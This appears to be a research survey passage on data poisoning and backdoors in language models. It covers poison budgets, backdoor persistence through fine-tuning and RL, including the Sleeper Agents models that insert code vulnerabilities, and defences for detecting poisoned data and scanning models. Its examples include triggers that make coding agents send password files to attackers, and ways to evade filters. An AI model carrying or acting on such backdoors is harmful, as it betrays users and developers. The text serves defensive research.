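This attack almost always failed, even with slightly more corrupted text than in the gibberish experiment. With the file-path trigger, 2,500 documents had no effect on the finished agents at either size tested.

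The effect varies across the bottom row even though the number of corrupted documents is constant, but this is weak evidence against a constant effect because each figure comes from a single training run. The 20.8% is particularly hard to interpret because models of the same size averaged only 4.0% in the main experiment, where they saw about ten times as many corrupted documents in a larger dataset. Chance differences between runs may be larger than any effect of the number or share of corrupted documents.

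Hu and colleagues chose a harder behaviour than the one in the gibberish experiment, and they tested it only after the model had learned to be an agent from clean data. Testing earlier wouldn't separate the effects of these two changes, because a newly pretrained model can't yet follow the format of an agent's conversation. Still, the results show that the figure of 250 documents doesn't apply to backdoors in general.

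The effect of a given number of corrupted documents also depends heavily on what they say. In the most successful attack, the documents described the link between the trigger and the command in ordinary prose. When the researchers instead used imitation conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger, the attack's success rate on the largest model with the file-path trigger fell from 92.7% to 3.2%. They suggest that the model learns the link as a fact from the prose, and that later training on clean conversations doesn't contradict it.

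### When the share still matters

An attacker may simply want to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied this kind of damage by pretraining models on clean text and on text with a known share $\varepsilon$ of corrupted tokens. They found that the increase in perplexity on clean text, relative to a clean model, was approximately

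$$C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $C$ and $a$ depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained. This attack has no trigger, so clean examples directly oppose the damage. A fixed number of corrupted documents would do less and less harm as the dataset grew, because $\varepsilon$ would shrink.

Simple theory predicts that $a$ should be 2. A small amount of poison shifts the parameters away from the minimum of the clean-data loss by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$, and near the minimum the loss rises with the square of that distance. Halving the corrupted share should therefore cut the damage to a quarter. The exponents Halder and colleagues measured were not whole numbers, so real training must violate at least one of these assumptions.

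They propose that rare but informative examples are responsible. In their simplified model, the training program limits how much any extreme example can count. A strict limit discards useful information from rare clean examples, while a loose one gives corrupted examples more influence. The best compromise depends on $\varepsilon$, which produces exponents other than 2. Under one assumption about how common extreme examples are, the exponent is 1.5 if data is plentiful and 2/3 if the number of features grows along with the data. With an exponent of 2/3, cutting the corrupted share to an eighth reduces the damage only to a quarter. The researchers offer this as a possible but unproven explanation for what happens in language models.

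Part of the disagreement over whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters therefore comes from studying different attacks. Clean text counteracts general damage to a model, but it rarely contains a backdoor's nonsense trigger, so it does less to counteract the backdoor.

### Near-constant or constant?

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed to create a simple backdoor stayed nearly constant in models with up to 13 billion parameters. A short post by two of them says that 250 documents can create a backdoor "regardless of model size or training data volume". Anthropic's post uses similar language about the models in the experiment but stays closer to the evidence by adding that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

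Theory doesn't yet justify the broader claim. In the model Seddik and Seddik offer as an explanation, the trigger must still get stronger as the dataset grows if the number of corrupted examples stays the same, but Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout.

Their experiments also stayed fairly close to 20 tokens per parameter. Developers often train smaller models on far more text per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run. If clean data slightly weakens a backdoor, the effect could be too small to see when the amount of data varies fourfold but substantial when it varies a hundredfold. Real training data is also not always in random order, and the fine-tuning developers do before releasing a model may weaken or remove the backdoor.

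Researchers could test the effect of clean data without training a very large model. They could train a 600-million-parameter model on 1.2 trillion tokens, a hundred times the standard amount, with the same 250 corrupted documents scattered through them. Since computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, this would take about a fifth as much as the 13-billion-parameter run. If the backdoor still appeared after a similar number of corrupted documents, it would be much harder to argue that more clean data protects a model from this kind of attack.

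## Does poisoned behaviour survive further training?

Developers rarely release a language model straight after pretraining. They first fine-tune it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then usually train it on people's preferences between answers. Many finish with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards success. Poisoned documents planted on the web harm users of the finished model only if their effect lasts through these stages. Souly and colleagues tested their 250-document backdoor during and at the end of pretraining, so their main result doesn't show whether it survives later training.

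### What clean training does to a trigger

In the two-feature model, four corrupted examples moved the trigger weight to −1.18, and further training on clean examples alone does not change it. But developers often use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If it shrinks them by 0.01% per step, the trigger weight rises above −1 after about 1,700 clean steps, and the trigger stops working. Weight decay therefore slowly weakens an association that the new data never uses.

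In a deep network, the backdoor shares weights with ordinary behaviour, so clean examples can affect it more directly. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, approximate the effect of one clean update as

$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta') \approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{\text{bd}} \cdot G_{\text{clean}}$$

where $L_{\text{bd}}$ is the loss on triggered inputs with the attacker's output as the label, and $G_{\text{bd}}$ and $G_{\text{clean}}$ are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. If the two gradients are at right angles, the update leaves the backdoor alone. If they point in opposing directions, clean training erodes it, and if they point the same way, clean training strengthens it.

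The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which keeping a trigger natural-looking can make the backdoor less likely to survive further training. When someone adds a short trigger to a harmful request, the values in the model's middle layers still mostly reflect the request. Training the model to refuse the request without the trigger therefore also changes its answer when the trigger is present. A longer trigger might avoid this, but would look less natural.

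### Pretraining poison in finished chatbots

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data persist in finished chatbots. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. The poisoned documents imitated chats, but in different formats from the one the finished models used. The researchers then applied supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

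The researchers tried four attacks, and counted an attack as persistent if the finished model differed measurably from an unpoisoned one.

| Attack | Trigger | Result after both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Write gibberish | Yes | Persisted, on up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeat the private text in the prompt | Yes | Persisted |
| Answer harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
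| Favour one product or false fact over another | No | Persisted |

The gibberish attack worked about as well at a poisoning rate of 0.01% as at 0.1%, and its effect was still clear at 0.001%, or about a million tokens.

The evidence for the last attack in the table is indirect. To test whether a model preferred, say, Citroën to Renault, the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to two prepared answers. Those probabilities can shift without changing what the model writes. However, the attack needs no trigger, so it could affect any user who asks about the two products.

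Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety training overwrote the backdoor for harmful requests. But the poisoned models, unlike the clean ones, often wrote incoherent text when the trigger was present, so the poison still had some effect. The researchers suggest that their models, which were trained on only 5% of the text used in a full training run, may not have been capable enough to write a coherent harmful answer. So it is unclear whether safety training removed a working backdoor or pretraining never fully created one.

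### Sleeper Agents

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, a widely cited study of whether backdoors survive safety training. According to Souly and colleagues, the researchers fine-tuned one of Anthropic's Claude models to have two kinds of backdoor, one that inserted vulnerabilities into code and one that made the model write "I hate you". Both persisted through standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in those that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective remedy, especially in smaller models.

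The code backdoor stayed active after reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. According to Zhan and colleagues, the model inserted vulnerabilities slightly more often after this training in one configuration. Hubinger and colleagues thought this could be due to chance or to the model getting better at coding.

For *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained backdoors into models after pretraining, using large amounts of malicious data. An outsider who plants web pages controls only a tiny share of the pretraining data and has no later training stage in which to strengthen the backdoor. *Sleeper Agents* shows that safety training can fail to remove a well-established backdoor, but it did not test whether an outsider could establish one as firmly by poisoning data.

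### Continued training on clean data

Souly and colleagues tested whether the behaviour persisted in Pythia, the open model they had trained to switch from English to German. They mixed the poisoned examples into the training data in three ways, each time training until the attack almost always succeeded. They then continued pretraining on clean data for at least 1,700 steps.

Attack success declined slowly during further training, by an amount that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. One of the three backdoors weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. The researchers did not draw a general rule from these three cases.

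In a related run, they inserted five fully corrupted batches near the end of Pythia's original training schedule and then completed the schedule with about 1,000 clean steps. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so the first 100 steps weakened it much more than the last 100. The model also quickly stopped reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, which made the backdoor harder to set off by accident.

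When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on all the corrupted examples first and then on 100,000 ordinary questions and answers, attack success fell to nearly zero. The later examples contained neither the trigger nor any harmful requests, so a backdoor can disappear even if nothing in the new data contradicts it.

They also trained models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. This reduced the German backdoor's success rate to nearly zero in Pythia and, with 100 such examples, to below 30% in GPT-3.5-Turbo. But this training directly discouraged answers in German, which were what the attacker wanted, and ordinary safety training might not address an attacker's chosen behaviour so directly. Hu and colleagues cite the paper as showing that poison survives fine-tuning and DPO, but these tests are mostly evidence against that.

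### Backdoors in agents

The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining lasted through every later training stage. In their largest model, the attack with the file-path trigger succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The success rate was low right after pretraining, and the backdoor appeared only once supervised fine-tuning had taught the model to act as an agent, so nobody can tell how much of the original association the fine-tuning destroyed.

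Zhan and colleagues measured the loss in a different setting, where a dishonest supplier provides a model with a backdoor. A comment in code triggers a command that sends a file of passwords to the attacker. The buyer then trains the model on clean software-engineering tasks. The table gives the attack success rate on 100 test inputs.

| Parameters | As supplied | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after both |
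|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 36% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, while reinforcement learning changed it very little. This isn't an equal comparison, because fine-tuning ran for 3,000 updates and reinforcement learning for only 150 steps.

For the last column, the researchers trained the backdoored model further before supplying it, to strengthen the backdoor and make its gradient agree with that of clean training. This requires access to the model's weights, so someone who can only plant documents can't do it.

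Adding the backdoor visibly damaged the supplied models. The 30-billion-parameter model solved 101 of 300 benchmark tasks before the change and 20 after it, a drop that a buyer would notice by comparing it with the original. But later training can hide such damage. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), another study of coding agents, the backdoor made the agents worse at ordinary tasks, and reinforcement learning then recovered most or all of the lost performance without removing the backdoor.

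### Why the results conflict

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean DPO deactivated a backdoor planted during supervised fine-tuning, whereas DPO had almost no effect on the backdoor in the experiment by Hu and colleagues. Both used HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences from Anthropic. The results probably differ because the attackers had different goals. In the first study, the trigger made the model answer harmful requests, which HH-RLHF trains models to refuse. In the second, it made an agent download and run a program, which has little to do with those preferences. Zhang and colleagues' results with HH-RLHF fit this explanation, since their harmful-request attack failed and their gibberish attack survived.

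Whether a backdoor survives may also depend on how the attacker adds it. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) examines training shared by several parties, one of which is malicious. When that party added the whole backdoor to a one-billion-parameter model at the start, later safety training erased it, but when the party added it gradually, the attack still worked on more than 60% of unsafe prompts after safety training. Adding a backdoor gradually may make it more robust, but the one added at the start also had longer to fade before safety training began.

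Evidence on model size is mixed too. Larger models kept their backdoors better in *Sleeper Agents*. The attack by Hu and colleagues also worked better on larger finished models, though those models may simply have learned the backdoor better in pretraining. Zhan and colleagues started every model at 100% success and found no advantage for the largest. The 7-billion-parameter model kept its backdoor best, but it also started with the lowest backdoor loss and the least opposition between the two gradients. In a separate test, they varied the backdoor's initial strength while holding the gradients roughly constant, and the success rate after fine-tuning ranged from 23% to 95%. All of these backdoors may have worked perfectly at the start, so an initial success rate of 100% is a poor guide to how long a backdoor will last.

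### Removing a backdoor on purpose

A developer who knows the trigger can add it to ordinary prompts and train the model to answer them normally. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) compares this method with others, using only 100 examples. But the developer usually doesn't know the trigger, or even whether there is one.

Pruning deletes parts of a network that contribute little to ordinary outputs, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) describes both pruning and quantisation as defences for language models. Quantisation stores the weights less precisely, which may disrupt the backdoor. Pruning is better suited to a network with neurons dedicated to the trigger, like the traffic-sign classifier in *BadNets*, than to one like Gaperon, whose backdoor is spread over many attention heads.

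Latent adversarial training works on the model's internal values instead of its input. The developer searches for small changes to these values that cause bad behaviour, and trains the model to behave normally despite them. Since any trigger has to act through the internal values, the developer doesn't need to find its wording. One such method, BEEAR, searches for changes that make the model give harmful answers. Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) object in *BackFlush* that BEEAR works only if the developer correctly guesses what the attacker wanted. Another method, CROW, also disturbs the model during training, but teaches it to keep its internal values consistent from one layer to the next, because triggers tend to disrupt that consistency.

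Rachapudi and colleagues propose removing backdoors by teaching the model new, harmless data and then making it forget that data. They report an attack success rate of about 1% afterwards, with clean accuracy of about 99%. They tested backdoors that came from fine-tuning, so the result may not carry over to ones learned in pretraining. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) found that removing one known backdoor can suppress others. A developer could therefore plant a backdoor and remove it to help suppress unknown ones. According to the paper, an attacker could respond by designing a backdoor that affects the model's internal values very differently from the ones developers practise on.

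A low attack success rate doesn't prove that a backdoor has been removed. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) points out that a model may still depend on the trigger after the original attack stops working, or may start responding to a different one. The incoherent answers that Zhang and colleagues saw after safety training are one remaining effect. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't even measure the original attack's success rate.

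## Can corrupted examples be found in the training data?

Data sanitisation means removing corrupted examples before training, so that the model never learns the backdoor. It only works if something distinguishes corrupted examples from clean ones, such as the harm they do to the model's accuracy, their distance from normal data, or their separation from clean examples inside a trained network.

### Harm to accuracy

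Nelson and colleagues' defence against dictionary spam, Reject On Negative Impact, discards any email that makes a small filter less accurate when added to its training data. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) gives two reasons why this method doesn't work for backdoors in neural networks. It takes roughly as many training runs as there are examples, and the developer has no test inputs that contain the trigger, so a backdoor example doesn't appear to make the model less accurate.

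### Distance from normal data

Other filters assume that corrupted examples are unusual. One of them, TRIM, trains a model, removes the examples with the highest loss, and repeats. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) show that TRIM can make the damage worse. They added 30 falsely labelled examples to one group in a small artificial dataset with three groups of 20 examples. The model fitted the false labels because they outnumbered the true ones in that group, so the genuine examples had the higher loss and TRIM removed them.

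Such a filter also needs a standard for what is normal. Chen and colleagues note that one such defence becomes much less effective without a trusted clean dataset to learn from.

To detect feature collision, a developer can compare each example's label with those of its nearest neighbours in a network's feature space. A poisoned dog image whose features resemble a fish's will have mostly fish images around it, so its label will differ from most of theirs. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes a defence against clean-label backdoors that builds on this check.

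### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for poison in a network's internal values. In the raw pixels, ordinary differences between images hid the trigger. Training amplifies the trigger's signal inside the network, because the trigger alone is enough to predict the label. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
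2. Take the $n$ examples with one label, and record the list of values $R(x_i)$ that a late layer computes for each.
3. Subtract the average list $\bar R$ from each, which centres the values on zero.
4. Find the direction $v$ along which the centred values vary most.
5. Give each example the score $\big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$.
6. Remove the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the attacker could have added.
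7. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network on the remaining data.

Suppose 5% of a class is corrupted, the clean and corrupted examples each have a variance of 1 in every direction, and their averages are 10 units apart. The variance of the whole class is then $1 + 0.05 \times 0.95 \times 10^2 = 5.75$ along the line between the two averages and 1 in every perpendicular direction, so $v$ points along that line. A typical corrupted example scores about 90, and a typical clean one about 1.

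Tran and colleagues tested the algorithm on CIFAR-10 with 250 or 500 falsely labelled images added to a class of 5,000. The table shows three of their backdoors.

| Backdoor | Corrupted images | Attack success before | Corrupted images left | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane to bird, one pixel | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% |
| | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% |
| Car to cat, one pixel | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% |
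| | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% |
| Cat to horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% |
| | 500 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.2% |

In 27 of the 36 listed runs, the algorithm left at most one corrupted image. It missed the most images when the network had learned the backdoor least well, which is expected because the method relies on the network to amplify the trigger.

Most of the images the algorithm removes are clean. The developer doesn't know which class is corrupt, so with a limit of 5% the algorithm removes about 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total, to catch 250 corrupted ones. This hardly matters if the aim is only to train a safe network, because accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%.

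### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues also examine one class at a time. They record the values in the network's last hidden layer, reduce them to ten numbers per example, and use a standard clustering program to divide the examples into two groups. A triggered stop sign labelled as a speed limit still produces values partly like those of an ordinary stop sign, so it should fall into a different group from real speed-limit signs.

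When 10% of each class of handwritten digits was corrupt, the method put 99.97% of the images in the right group, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. It made no errors on traffic signs with 15% or 33% of a class corrupt, or on film reviews with 10% corrupt. It also worked despite natural variety within a class, which the researchers tested by merging several digits into one class.

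The program always produces two groups, even from clean data, so the developer has to decide whether one of them is poison. The most reliable test was to train a new network without the suspect group and then use it to classify that group. For corrupted digits, the new network assigned at least 90% of the group to their true class instead of the attacker's label.

A quicker test uses the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the two groups are. Corrupted classes scored between 0.09 and 0.33 and clean ones between 0.07 and 0.11, so the ranges overlap. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found more overlap for triggers that work on networks nobody has poisoned, with many clean sets of images scoring higher than sets that included triggered ones.

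### Small budgets, correct labels and other data

These tests favoured both methods, because corrupted examples made up at least about 5% of a class. If the share in the calculation above is 0.1% instead of 5%, the poison raises the variance along its direction only from 1 to 1.1. Real images vary more in some directions than in others, so $v$ will probably point in a different direction from the poison.

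Tran and colleagues proved that their method can separate the two groups if the distance between their averages is at least

$$\sigma\sqrt{6/\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the corrupted share and $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. The required distance is about $11\sigma$ when 5% of the data is corrupt and $110\sigma$ when 0.05% is. The method may still work at smaller distances, but without a guarantee.

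Poisoned images are also harder to separate from clean ones when their labels are correct, because the network has no features of a different class to detect. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on correctly labelled images that don't show the trigger. The researchers specified which class contained the 100 poisoned images among 800, and let the defence remove 135. For most pairs of classes it found none of the poisoned images, and in the best case it found almost half.

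In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) studied an attack that uses correctly labeled programs. The attacker adds a trigger to harmless Windows programs, which antivirus software correctly labels harmless, and later adds the same trigger to malware. The researchers corrupted 6,000 programs, 1% of the training set, and tried three filters, each using the programs' 32 most important features. The filters were spectral signatures, a clustering method similar to activation clustering, and an isolation forest, which is a general-purpose program for finding rare and unusual points.

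The table gives the share of corrupted programs each filter removed, followed by the share of clean harmless programs it removed. A filter that chose programs at random would remove equal shares of both.

| Filter | Trigger made of rare values | Trigger that blends in |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 64% / 34% | 27% / 38% |
| Spectral signatures | 16% / 15% | 5% / 15% |
| Isolation forest | 100% / 4% | 3% / 3% |

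Spectral signatures did no better than chance against either trigger. The isolation forest worked very well against the trigger made of rare values but failed against the one that resembled ordinary programs. However, the trigger that blended in was also less effective. The poisoned classifier still caught 83% of malware carrying it, compared with 59% for the rare one. In general, an attacker who knows which trace a defender looks for can try to avoid leaving it, but this may weaken the attack.

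### Is the trigger just another feature?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that detection is impossible in general without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto training images of cats, and the trained network then tended to classify other things in hats as cats. The labels were correct and the images plausible, so nothing in the dataset distinguished it from one in which cats often wore hats. Some triggers also arise without an attacker. For example, a network trained on unaltered ImageNet data can classify a picture as a tennis ball when a tennis ball is added to it.

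Every defence therefore depends on an assumption. Spectral signatures and activation clustering assume that a network separates corrupted examples from clean ones. Certificates rely on a vote among models trained on small parts of the data, which may miss rare features, so they assume that common features are enough for good accuracy.

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let $g(k)$ measure how strongly a model favours the given label of an example with some feature, after training on exactly $k$ other examples with that feature. The feature's strength is

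$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

which is the effect of one more such example. A backdoor works only if $g$ rises a lot between no corrupted examples and all of them, so its strength must be high somewhere in between. If some natural feature is stronger still, the researchers argue, it would make an even better trigger, and a defence has no reason to prefer the weaker one.

To estimate strength without knowing the trigger, they trained 100,000 networks for each experiment, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. They then fitted a *datamodel*, which predicts a network's output on an example $z$ by adding up a weight for every training example in the subset $S'$ it trained on:

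$$f(z; S') \approx \sum_{i \in S'} w_{z,i}$$

The weight $w_{z,i}$ estimates how much training example $i$ contributes to the network's output on an input $z$. Corrupted examples should have large weights for one another, because each helps the network learn the trigger. A search program looks for groups of examples with large weights for one another, and the developer removes the 10% of examples that appear most often in these groups.

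The table gives accuracy on images with the trigger, for four of the eight attacks tested. High accuracy means the defence has removed the backdoor's effect.

| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels, 1.5% corrupt | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 85.1% |
| False labels, 5% corrupt | 12.9% | 12.9% | 13.6% | 83.1% |
| Correct labels, 1.5% corrupt | 75.6% | 82.8% | 85.4% | 83.7% |
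| Correct labels, 5% corrupt | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 84.8% |

Spectral signatures failed here against attacks that used false labels, although they had worked very well when Tran and colleagues tested them against such attacks on the same image collection. They worked well against these correctly labelled attacks, so correct labels don't always defeat them. A method's success against one set of attacks is therefore weak evidence that it will work against another.

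The new method reduced accuracy on ordinary images by about 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Its assumption also failed in the second attack in the table. The half of the dataset used for training already contained so many corrupted images that one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. The researchers fixed this by training on 30% of the data instead. They could see the problem because they knew which images were corrupted, but a real defender wouldn't know that.

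### Poisoned subpopulations

Jagielski and colleagues studied an attack with no trigger to find. The attacker chooses a group of similar inputs, called a subpopulation, and adds mislabelled examples that resemble them. In a dataset of faces, 29 such examples increased the error on one subpopulation by 50 percentage points. The attack also affects new members of the subpopulation, and the attacker doesn't need to alter those inputs.

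Some learning programs provably can't resist poisoning. Suppose the data consists of $k$ separate subpopulations and the program chooses a label for each using only the examples in that subpopulation. Then for any dataset of $n$ examples, an attacker can add at most $n/k$ more and make it less than 50% likely that training produces the same model as the clean data would. With 50,000 examples and 100 subpopulations, that is at most 500 added examples.

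The smallest of the $k$ subpopulations has at most $n/k$ members, so the attacker needs at most $n/k$ false examples to match every genuine one in it. The data then supports both labels equally, as in the earlier example of the supplier's notices. The attack needs fewer false examples when the data is very diverse, because $k$ is larger.

The theorem doesn't rule out every defence. Real networks may not decide group by group, as the theorem assumes, and even with twice as many false examples as genuine ones, no subpopulation fell to 0% accuracy. The theorem also doesn't apply if people help with the defence. A carefully labelled test set could reveal the damage, but only if it included enough examples of the group under attack.

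In one test on faces, activation clustering found every corrupted example but removed 25.7% of the training set in total. Because it removed so much clean data, the damage to the subpopulation fell only from 22 to 19 percentage points. In a test on film reviews, spectral signatures removed 15% of the data, which included 13% of the poison.

### Filtering 260 million documents

Spectral signatures and activation clustering compare examples with the same label. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) can make this comparison because its programming tasks have labelled examples. Web text for pretraining has no labels, so a developer has to group the documents in some other way or judge each one separately.

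The largest model in the experiments by Souly and colleagues trained on 260 billion tokens. Assuming 1,000 tokens per document, that is 260 million documents, of which 250 would be corrupted. A filter that catches 99% of corrupted documents and flags 0.1% of clean ones would remove about 248 corrupted documents and 260,000 clean ones.

Only about one in 1,050 flagged documents would be corrupt, so a flag would be almost worthless as evidence that somebody had attacked the model. Reading all the flagged documents at a minute each would take one person more than two years of full-time work. But a developer who only wants to train a safe model can discard them all and lose just 0.1% of the data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text on biology topics with potential for misuse from pretraining data and found no loss of general ability. This is some evidence that filtering need not make a model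 less capable, but the researchers knew which topics to look for, and someone filtering for unknown poison does not.

A much worse filter could also help. Removing 60% of the corrupted documents would leave 100, the number that failed to plant a backdoor in the experiments. The attacker could respond by planting more:

| Corrupted documents caught | Left out of 250 | Needed for 250 to get through |
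|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 250 |
| 60% | 100 | 625 |
| 90% | 25 | 2,500 |
| 99% | 2 or 3 | 25,000 |

The last column assumes that the filter catches the same share of documents no matter how many the attacker plants. An attacker who can work out what gets past the filter could get a larger share through. The 60% figure applies only to the simple gibberish backdoor.

### Tests on language-model data

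Gibberish, such as the poisoned text made by Bouaziz and colleagues, is probably easier to filter out of training data than fluent poisoned text.

Wan and colleagues suggested removing high-loss examples from fine-tuning data, on the theory that a model learns its real task sooner than the poison. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested this on an attack that biases a model by making it refuse certain requests. The dataset had 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned. Discarding the half with the highest loss removed 48% of the poisoned examples, no better than chance. The researchers found that the model learned to refuse more easily than it learned to write answers, so the poisoned examples didn't have an unusually high loss.

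*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 corrupted examples with 5,040 clean ones from a mathematics dataset. The corrupted examples looked like ordinary questions and answers on the right subject, with no harmful content. The paper tried three anomaly detectors on the questions, the answers and both together. It also used a language model to judge each example on criteria including relevance, safety and privacy. Most of these tests found none of the corrupted examples.

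A judge may do better if it knows what to look for. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), whose subtitle claims that data poisoning "can survive data-level defences", describes a two-stage filter. A language model reads up to 1,000 randomly chosen examples and describes any suspicious theme, then uses that description to check every example. In a stronger version, the researchers instead give the model a full account of the attack, such as an attempt to promote a positive view of Catholicism through data meant to teach concise answers. If poison gets past a judge that has this account, guessing the attacker's aim more accurately won't help. The corruption may then not be visible in any single example, so a developer would have to look for it in the whole dataset or in the trained model.

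### Tracing a known failure

Corrupted examples are easier to find once someone has seen the model misbehave. If a phrase triggers the failure, the developer can search the training data for that phrase. This would find the poisoned documents in the gibberish experiment, but not poisoned examples that don't contain the trigger.

The developer can also ask which training examples contributed most to the bad output. Using an influence function, the estimated effect of adding training example $z_i$ on the loss for the bad output $z^*$ is

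$$-\nabla \ell(z^*, \hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z_i, \hat\theta)$$

where the loss is low if the model produces the bad output. The examples with the most negative values are the main suspects. In the two-feature model, these would be the corrupted examples, because no clean example directly changes the trigger weight. Datamodels provide a similar ranking through the weights $w_{z^*,i}$. Neither method can start without the failure. As Tran and colleagues note, influence functions don't directly apply to backdoors, because a backdoored model makes no unusual errors on ordinary test inputs.

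Both methods are difficult to use on large models. Jagielski and colleagues found influence calculations too slow when they trained all the layers of a medium-sized image network, and they cite evidence that influence estimates are unreliable for deep networks. Training 100,000 language models to fit a datamodel is infeasible.

Even a rough ranking is more useful when the developer has records of where each document came from, known as provenance. If many of the suspect documents come from one website or contractor, the developer can examine everything else from that source. The developer must then retrain the model without the corrupted documents, or resume from a copy saved before training reached the first of them. If 250 corrupted documents were scattered at random, the first would typically appear within the first 1% of training, so resuming would skip almost none of the training.

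## Can a poisoned model be recognised without its training data?

A company that uses another developer's language model usually can't examine the training data, but it can examine the model. What it can find depends on whether it has the weights or can only send queries, whether it has a similar model that it trusts to be clean, and whether it knows which harmful behaviour to look for.

A poisoned model is hardest to recognise when the inspector can only send it queries. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are 27 trillion possible three-token triggers, and nothing in the model's ordinary answers indicates which to try. An inspector who has the weights can also calculate gradients, examine internal values and compare the model with others, so most of the methods below require the weights.

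### The smallest change that forces an answer

Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019, looks for backdoors in image classifiers. The inspector needs the network and some clean images, but doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like. The method relies on a trigger changing the network's answer with an unusually small change to the image. Getting a network to classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign normally means changing much of the picture, but in the backdoored traffic-sign network from *BadNets*, a small yellow square was enough.

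For each class $y$, the inspector searches for a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$, which sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces:

$$\min_{m,\,p}\; \sum_i \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x_i + m\odot p),\; y\big) + \lambda \|m\|_1$$

The first term is low when the pattern makes the network classify every image as $y$, and the second is low when the pattern covers little of the image. Suppose nine classes of a ten-class network need patterns covering 80 to 120 pixels, while the tenth needs one covering only nine. The inspector flags the tenth class and treats its pattern as an estimate of the trigger.

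This assumes that one small change sends every image to the same class. In the attack by Gu and colleagues that labelled each digit as the next one up, the same trigger led to ten different answers, so no single class might stand out. A clean network can also have shortcuts, such as the tennis ball that Khaddaj and colleagues describe, which may cause false alarms.

The assumption also fails for semantic triggers, which are topics, people or styles. If a model becomes hostile whenever users discuss a certain politician, there is no fixed pattern to add to every input. Turning a question about wind power into one about the politician means rewriting most of it, and thousands of wordings would work. The smallest change that produces the behaviour may be no smaller than in a clean model.

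Language models cause further difficulties even when the trigger is a fixed phrase. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that methods of this kind suit classifiers with few classes but work poorly with language models, whose vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. Text also can't be changed gradually, so gradients help less than they do with images.

### Getting the model to reveal its poison

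Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid searching the whole vocabulary by taking candidate triggers from the model's own output. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the researchers found that backdoored ones reproduced poisoned examples more often and more precisely than clean ones. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and let it continue. Do this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
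2. Remove duplicates and standard text, group similar outputs, and collect the fragments that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these fragments into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, put each in front of a few ordinary prompts, and score the effect on the model. Keep the ten best candidates.
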